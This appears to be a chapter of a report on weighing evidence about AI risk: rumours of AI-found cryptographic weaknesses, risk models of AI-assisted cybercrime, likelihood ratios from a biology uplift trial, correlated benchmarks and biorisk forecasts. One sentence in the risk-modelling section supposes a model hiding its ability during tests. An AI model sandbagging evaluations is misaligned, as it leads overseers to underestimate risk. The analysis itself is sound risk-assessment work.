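*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects others' attempts to fill the gap. Cloudflare's chief executive, whose company had received a briefing, advised people to assume that RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, another common method, were affected. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda inferred from the NSA's guidance that the discovery might be a way to attack a common type of elliptic curve without a quantum computer. The security expert Bruce Schneier had heard from a reliable source that one such curve was "broken", but cautioned that cryptographers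 use the word differently from most people. They may call a system broken if an attack takes 2^100 steps instead of the intended 2^128, even though nobody could carry out either attack.

Soghoian also points out that NIST's statement of confidence appears to concern only the published lattice research, so quoting it as a reply to the secret findings would be a mistake. The silence of academic cryptographers isn't reassuring either because, as he understands it, those who know the details have promised secrecy and could lose access if they spoke.

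The claim that AI found real weaknesses is still fairly well supported. Two competing companies found them separately, and three government bodies confirmed that AI companies had disclosed such findings. Anthropic and OpenAI are also going to the expense of replacing their own encryption in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now. In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), six other companies, including Google and Microsoft, also support a faster switch. Their support is weaker evidence because companies were already planning the switch, and some of them sell services that could help customers make it.

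It is much less certain how serious the weaknesses are, and the official reassurance is as hard to check as the rumours. If an attack is practical, its discoverers could demonstrate it without revealing how it works. An independent panel would create new keys and ask the company to recover the secret keys. If the attack is still too slow to run, they can't demonstrate it this way, and outsiders must rely on experts who have read the details.

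The secret findings, unlike the lattice papers, have already changed official advice. Soghoian reports that NIST is reassessing its older standards and plans to retire them sooner. He worries that a panicked migration could take important systems down. The harm would fall mostly on organisations that can't check the reason for migrating.

### From assertion to replication

The table ranks forms of verification from weakest to strongest.

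| Form | Example | What it leaves uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Bare assertion | Employees' fears about unreleased models | Whether the models behave as described, and how often |
| Selected examples | A GPT-2 story that OpenAI published in 2019 after ten attempts | How good the typical result is |
| Published methods | OpenAI's description of how it ran ExploitGym on GPT-6 Astra | Whether the company followed them and reported every result |
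| Outside access | The AI Security Institute's tests of Mythos Preview | Who chose the testers, and what they were free to publish |
| Independent replication | The attack on the smallest version of HAWK, which anyone can try on new keys | Whether the result matters outside the test |

The ranking applies to individual claims, so one announcement can contain claims at several levels. Anyone can rerun the Lean check on Anthropic's lattice theorem, so the theorem ranks at the top. The conclusion that the attack would never become practical was the company's own judgement.

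Even a replicated result can mislead if the company published only its successes. Suppose an AI company attacks 40 encryption systems and announces the two it weakened. Readers learn nothing about the other 38, which might have withstood a month of work or only an afternoon. CIRG therefore asked the companies to disclose what they tried, which systems held up and how much effort they spent on each.

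### Alarms and dismissals that failed

OpenAI's alarm about GPT-2 in February 2019 looked excessive by that November, when the full model came out without the feared wave of abuse. But critics who dismissed the danger as a publicity stunt were wrong too. In May 2024, OpenAI announced that it had disrupted five covert influence campaigns that used its newer models to produce text, much the kind of misuse it had predicted. The campaigns had not reached many people, so OpenAI had correctly predicted the type of harm but, so far, had overstated its urgency.

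People made the same errors about cryptography in less than a week. Between 28 and 30 November 2026, people claimed that AI had broken RSA, but as of 5 December nobody had published evidence that it had. On 30 November, Nolan reported that some experts thought the rumours were overblown or based on mistakes. The experts had good reason to doubt the RSA claim, but anyone who concluded that AI companies had found no flaws in the encryption in use was wrong by 2 December.

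## Combine the evidence into one estimate

A developer deciding whether to release a model may have an alarming test score, a reassuring trial, a few incident reports and a warning from its own staff. It can combine this evidence using quantitative risk modelling, which estimates how often a particular kind of disaster will happen and how much harm it will do. The method is standard in other dangerous industries. American aviation rules, for example, limit a failure that would prevent a safe landing to less than once in a billion flight hours.

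### Building a risk model

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues at SaferAI, 2025) adapts the method to AI. The modeller chooses a scenario, such as a criminal gang attacking small businesses, and splits it into steps that must all succeed. The modeller then estimates the risk without AI from the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance that an attempt gets through every step, and the damage a successful attack does. Most of these figures come from base rates and past cases.

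The modeller then picks indicators, usually test scores, and asks experts how each figure would change if attackers had an AI model of a given ability. A typical question is how likely a gang would be to develop a certain kind of malware if its model could solve a particular hacking problem but nothing harder. Experts give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between them. A computer then draws a value for each figure from its range, multiplies the values together, and repeats this many times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the total is.

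Suppose, using invented numbers, that fifty gangs each make four attempts a year. Each attempt has a 20 percent chance of getting into a network, then a 25 percent chance of gaining control of it, then a 40 percent chance of doing damage before anyone steps in. Each success costs the victim $5 million.

| Case | Chance per attempt | Successes per year | Yearly damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.20 × 0.25 × 0.40 = 2% | 4 | $20 million |
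| AI doubles the chance of getting in, and nothing else changes | 0.40 × 0.25 × 0.40 = 4% | 8 | $40 million |
| The extra break-ins are into better-defended networks, so control becomes harder on average | 0.40 × 0.20 × 0.40 = 3.2% | 6.4 | $32 million |
| Defenders respond and halve the chance at the last step | 0.40 × 0.25 × 0.20 = 2% | 4 | $20 million |
| Easier break-ins attract 25 more gangs | 4% | 12 | $60 million |

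Doubling one step doubles the total only in the second row, where everything else stays fixed. A headline that turns "AI doubles break-in success" into "AI doubles the damage" relies on that unstated assumption. Murray and colleagues concede that their method leaves out the effect in the last row, although more people would probably attempt an attack that is more likely to work.

Uncertainty grows quickly when people multiply estimates. Suppose each of the six figures in the first row has a 90 percent chance of lying between half and double its stated value. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the 90 percent range for yearly damage runs from about $4 million to $110 million. If the errors all go the same way, it runs from about $300,000 to $1.3 billion. This can happen when a model hides its ability during tests, or the testers don't try hard enough, because experts who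 rely on the scores will then underestimate every step. Murray and colleagues expect this possibility to outweigh every other source of uncertainty once modellers include it.

The method's first large application was to cybercrime and espionage. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine models and found that the AI of autumn 2025 raised the expected damage in seven of them. Most of the estimates came from an AI model playing five different security experts. For ransomware attacks on smaller businesses, nine human experts also made estimates. Their probabilities were close to the AI model's, but they expected much larger increases in quantities such as the number of attackers, and their estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times as high. One human expert's figure for AI-assisted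 attackers was a third of the figure without AI, apparently because the expert overlooked the baseline. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. The models are more useful for finding the step experts disagree about most, where another test or trial would help.

### What four finishers out of 77 are worth

The Active Site trial can supply one of these figures, the effect of AI on a novice's chance of finishing laboratory work. Hong and colleagues reported that 4 of 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 with only the internet. A likelihood ratio measures how strongly this result favours "AI has no effect" over "AI doubles the completion rate".

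The quick way to calculate it takes the internet group's rate, 5/76 or 6.6 percent, as the true rate without AI. The AI group's true rate is then 6.6 percent if AI has no effect and 13.2 percent if AI doubles completion. The chance that exactly 4 of 77 people finish is C(77,4) × p⁴ × (1 − p)⁷³, where p is the true rate and C(77,4) is the number of ways to choose 4 people from 77. That comes to 17.6 percent with no effect and 1.4 percent with a doubling. C(77,4) cancels when one is divided by the other:

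(0.0658/0.1316)⁴ × (0.9342/0.8684)⁷³ = 0.0625 × 206.6 ≈ 12.9

The four successes favour a doubling by 16 to 1, but the 73 failures favour no effect by about 207 to 1, so together they favour no effect by about 13 to 1.

That is too strong, because the 6.6 percent comes from only five people. If the true rate without AI were 3.9 percent, a group of 76 would still produce five or more finishers about 17 percent of the time. The claim that AI doubles completion is only about the ratio between the two rates, so a fairer calculation finds the rates that best fit both groups under each hypothesis. If AI has no effect, the best fit is 9/153, or 5.9 percent, for both groups. If AI doubles completion, the best fit is 3.9 percent without AI and 7.8 percent with it.

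| Hypothesis | Chance of 5 in 76 without AI | Chance of 4 in 77 with AI | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | 17.6% | 19.4% | 3.4% |
| AI doubles completion | 9.8% | 13.5% | 1.3% |

The ratio is now 3.4/1.3, or about 2.6 to 1. This calculation is open to the objection that it uses the rates that best fit the data under each hypothesis. We can avoid choosing rates by considering only the nine people who finished. About half of them should come from the AI group if AI has no effect, and about two-thirds if it doubles completion. Four of the nine did, which favours no effect by about 2.5 to 1.

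For someone who began by thinking the two hypotheses equally likely, evidence of 13 to 1 against a doubling lowers its probability from 50 percent to 7 percent, which nearly settles the question. Evidence of 2.5 to 1 lowers it only to 29 percent.

A ratio also depends on which hypotheses it compares. Based on the same count of finishers, the result favours no effect over a 50 percent increase by only 1.5 to 1, but it favours no effect over a fivefold increase by about 33 to 1. This fits the organisers' interpretation in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*: "some confidence there was not a large effect".

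### Evidence that shares a cause

Likelihood ratios from different pieces of evidence can be multiplied only if the pieces are independent of each other both when the claim is true and when it is false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone puts the chance that a model could guide a novice to a weapon at 1 percent. The model then passes five biology tests, each with a likelihood ratio of 3. Multiplying the ratios gives 3⁵, or 243, which raises the estimate to 71 percent. But if all five tests measure the same underlying ability, a model that passes one will probably pass the others, whether or not it could guide a novice to a weapon. The combined ratio then stays near 3, and the estimate rises only to about 3 percent.

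Tests of AI models overlap heavily. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) studied 96 versions of AI models with scores on the same 12 tests. The average correlation between two tests was 0.79, and a single factor accounted for 79.4 percent of the variation in scores. About half of the variation in that factor was associated with release date, since newer models tend to be better at everything. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) similarly attributes 75 percent of the variation across 10 tests and 156 models to one factor. Both analyses took their scores from the same testing firm, Artificial Analysis, so the second is not independent confirmation of the first.

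These were mostly tests of general knowledge, reasoning and paid work. Scores on tests of dangerous knowledge also seem to rise with general ability. *Safetywashing* (2024) reports a correlation of about 0.81 between general ability and knowledge relevant to chemical weapons. A record score on such a test may therefore add little to the news that a company has released a better model.

The overlap is only partial. Zhu found that several factors predicted a model's score on a missing test slightly better than one factor did, though only with some statistical methods. A biology score is most informative when it differs from what you would predict from the model's other scores. In his essay for METR, Righetti also pointed out that when scores are correlated, a trial in one field can teach us something about dangers in others.

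Results from the same trial can overlap too. In the Active Site trial, AI users did better at cell culture, but cell culture was one of the three core tasks, and the same people did all three. Multiplying a ratio for cell culture by the 2.5 would count some of the same successes and failures twice.

News coverage can make one source look like several. The Washington Examiner, Engadget and the New York Times all reported on scientists who had used Claude for worrying biology research, but all three relied on Anthropic's account, so their articles added no support to it. By contrast, OpenAI and Anthropic separately discovered weaknesses in cryptography, so their findings did support each other.

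The remedy is to ask how surprising each new item would be to someone who already knew the earlier ones. For example, a model that has passed four biology tests might have a 95 percent chance of passing a fifth if it is dangerous and a 90 percent chance if it isn't. The fifth pass then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.06, whatever its ratio would have been on its own. A laboratory trial or a confirmed attack usually adds more than another test because it is evidence about a different step on the path to harm.

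### What forecasters expected

Some steps have hardly any data, so modellers have to ask people for estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. They estimated the chance that people would deliberately or accidentally cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test by early 2026.

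Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030. The institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had already reached it in April 2025.

A person who put the overall risk at 0.3 percent, and at 1.5 percent if AI met the condition, must have given the condition at most a 20 percent chance, because 20 percent of 1.5 is already 0.3. On learning that AI had met it, this person could raise the estimate to 1.5 percent. They could also conclude that the test was easier than they had thought and that passing it meant less, and so keep the estimate below 1.5 percent.

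Later forecasts look more like the second response. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey that the same institute ran for the Active Site trial, after o3 had met the condition. The median probability that 77 forecasters gave for a very similar disaster in 2028 was still 0.3 percent. This is only weak evidence that people had discounted the test, because the panel was different and some forecasters may not have known about o3.

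The 77 also predicted the trial's results. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, came closest, and the virologists were furthest off.

| Group | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The trial is much stronger evidence against these predictions than against the idea that AI doubles completion. If the AI group's true rate had been 27 percent, the chance of four or fewer finishers among 77 would have been less than one in a million. Only nine of the 153 people finished, which is too few to estimate the ratio between the groups well, but is strong evidence that few novices can do the work in eight weeks, with or without AI.

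Sixty-five of the forecasters answered again after seeing the results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the epidemic risk, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it, and the median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. The modest change seems reasonable, since the trial tested one kind of attacker using models that would soon be out of date. The forecasters also gave a median estimate of 0.7 percent if a future trial found that 25 percent of people succeeded with AI and only 5 percent without it. A fivefold effect in the laboratory would roughly double their estimate of the risk, presumably because an attacker would still have to complete the other steps.

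In the two surveys, experts made opposite mistakes. They expected AI to need years more to match virologists on a written test, but to help novices in a laboratory far more than it did. Shifting all their forecasts towards higher or lower risk would not have corrected both mistakes. The virologists' poor forecasts may mean that specialists forget how hard their work is for beginners, but only 17 virologists took part and the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

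The medians also don't show how widely the forecasters disagreed. Before the results, the middle half of the 77 estimates of epidemic risk ran from 0.005 to 1 percent, a 200-fold range, so the median of 0.3 percent doesn't represent a consensus among experts. The range was much narrower in the second round, after the forecasters had seen the trial's results and one another's predictions. Some of that agreement may come from people moving towards the group, which isn't evidence that the group is right.

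Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, reached similar numbers with a six-part risk model. The model covers only epidemics that kill more than 10,000 people and are started by individuals or groups of up to five. He estimated that the yearly chance would rise from 0.15 to 1.0 percent if AI enabled another 10 percent of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and helped attackers to plan. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the model put the rise at 0.1 to 0.6 percent. The institute helped to run a survey for Righetti's report, and both his estimate and the institute's own survey depend on the judgement of a small community, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources would be.

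Righetti's condition also requires more than a test score, and the Active Site results make it unlikely that mid-2025 models met it. His 1.0 percent figure therefore applies to what a later model might do, not to the risk from 2025 models.

### The costs of a false alarm and a missed warning

The decision about how to act on an estimate should also take into account the different harms of a false alarm and a missed warning. A company that responds to a false alarm may delay a useful product or set its filters to block legitimate scientific questions. If it misses a real warning, people may die whom a safeguard would have saved.

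If the choice is simply to act or not, acting is worthwhile when the probability of danger exceeds F/(F + M), where F is the harm from a false alarm and M the harm from a missed warning. This cut-off is 50 percent if the two harms are equal, and 1 percent if a missed warning does 99 times as much harm. This is why a government can sensibly prepare for something that probably won't happen. But a cut-off of 1 percent also means that up to 99 in 100 alarms will be false, and people may stop listening, which makes the next alarm less useful. A low cut-off is therefore best suited to actions that do little harm if the alarm is false.

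The same estimate can also justify opposite decisions about two models. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a new model has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous. If it is, it will do an average of $10 billion of damage for each year it is available without better safeguards. A six-month trial would settle the question, but delaying the release until the trial ends would cost $1 billion.

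If the model stays on the company's servers, the company can release it now and add safeguards if the trial goes badly. The expected damage in the meantime is 10 percent of $5 billion, or $500 million, which is less than the cost of waiting. If the company publishes the model's parameters, it can't take them back. With the same 10 percent probability, the expected damage over ten years is 10 percent of $100 billion, or $10 billion, so the company should wait for the trial.

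A company can also compromise by building a safeguard before it has to switch it on. Righetti thinks recent filters for questions about weapons took teams of engineers months to develop. A probability may be high enough to justify building the filter even if it is too low to justify refusing thousands of biologists' questions. Early practice can also reduce how many harmless questions the filter blocks.

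Forecasts can help price such measures. In the institute's 2025 survey, the median expert put the yearly epidemic risk at 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza. The estimate fell to 0.4 percent if leading models also stayed closed and protected against jailbreaks, and if major economies required companies that make DNA to screen their customers and orders. For an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, that reduction of 0.85 percentage points would prevent 850 expected deaths a year. Righetti equates 12,000 expected deaths with about $100 billion, so at that rate the measures would be worth about $7 billion a year. This calculation applies only if AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza, and the trial shows that the models of mid-2025 were far from doing so.

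### Numbers for events that have never happened

Many people distrust all such figures, and past attempts give them good reason. In 2006, the US Department of Homeland Security produced a detailed risk assessment of bioterrorism. The National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) criticised that assessment for mathematical mistakes, needless complexity and "models with fidelity far exceeding existing data". Modelling can also fail to produce agreement. Righetti notes that two scholars of nuclear terrorism, Matthew Bunn and John Mueller, used similar models and reached vastly different conclusions.

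We can't correct these numbers from experience any time soon. We would need about 190 years without an epidemic before the evidence favoured a yearly risk of 0.3 percent over one of 1.5 percent by 10 to 1, and the AI models in question would be out of use long before then.

The critics are right that nobody should read much into the difference between 1.0 and 1.2 percent. Righetti's 90 percent range for his higher estimate runs from 0.15 to 13 percent, so the top is more than 80 times the bottom. A sensible reader would keep the range and check whether the decision changes within it. If a safeguard is worth adopting at 0.15 percent, it is worth adopting throughout the range. If it is worth adopting only above 5 percent, the estimate is too uncertain to settle the decision, and quoting only the central figure would hide that.

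An official who gives no number but calls a risk "too speculative" to spend $1 billion on has still, in effect, decided that the probability multiplied by the harm the money would prevent is below $1 billion. Writing the figures down lets others find the one they disagree with. Murray and colleagues tested this on a small scale by secretly changing three of twelve probabilities before sending them to a security expert for review. The expert objected to all three. One reviewer is weak evidence, but nobody could run the same check on a report that only called each step "significantly" easier.

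Estimates for the separate steps can also be proved wrong within a few years, even when the final figure can't. The forecasts of the Active Site trial were, within a few months. One of the ransomware models predicts that once AI can reliably solve every task in a hacking test called BountyBench, the average gang will carry out substantially more attacks that both lock a victim's files and threaten to publish them. Murray and colleagues expect a rise large enough for security companies to see in their own data. If AI passes the test and attackers get access to that AI, but the rise doesn't come, the model's estimates will need revising.
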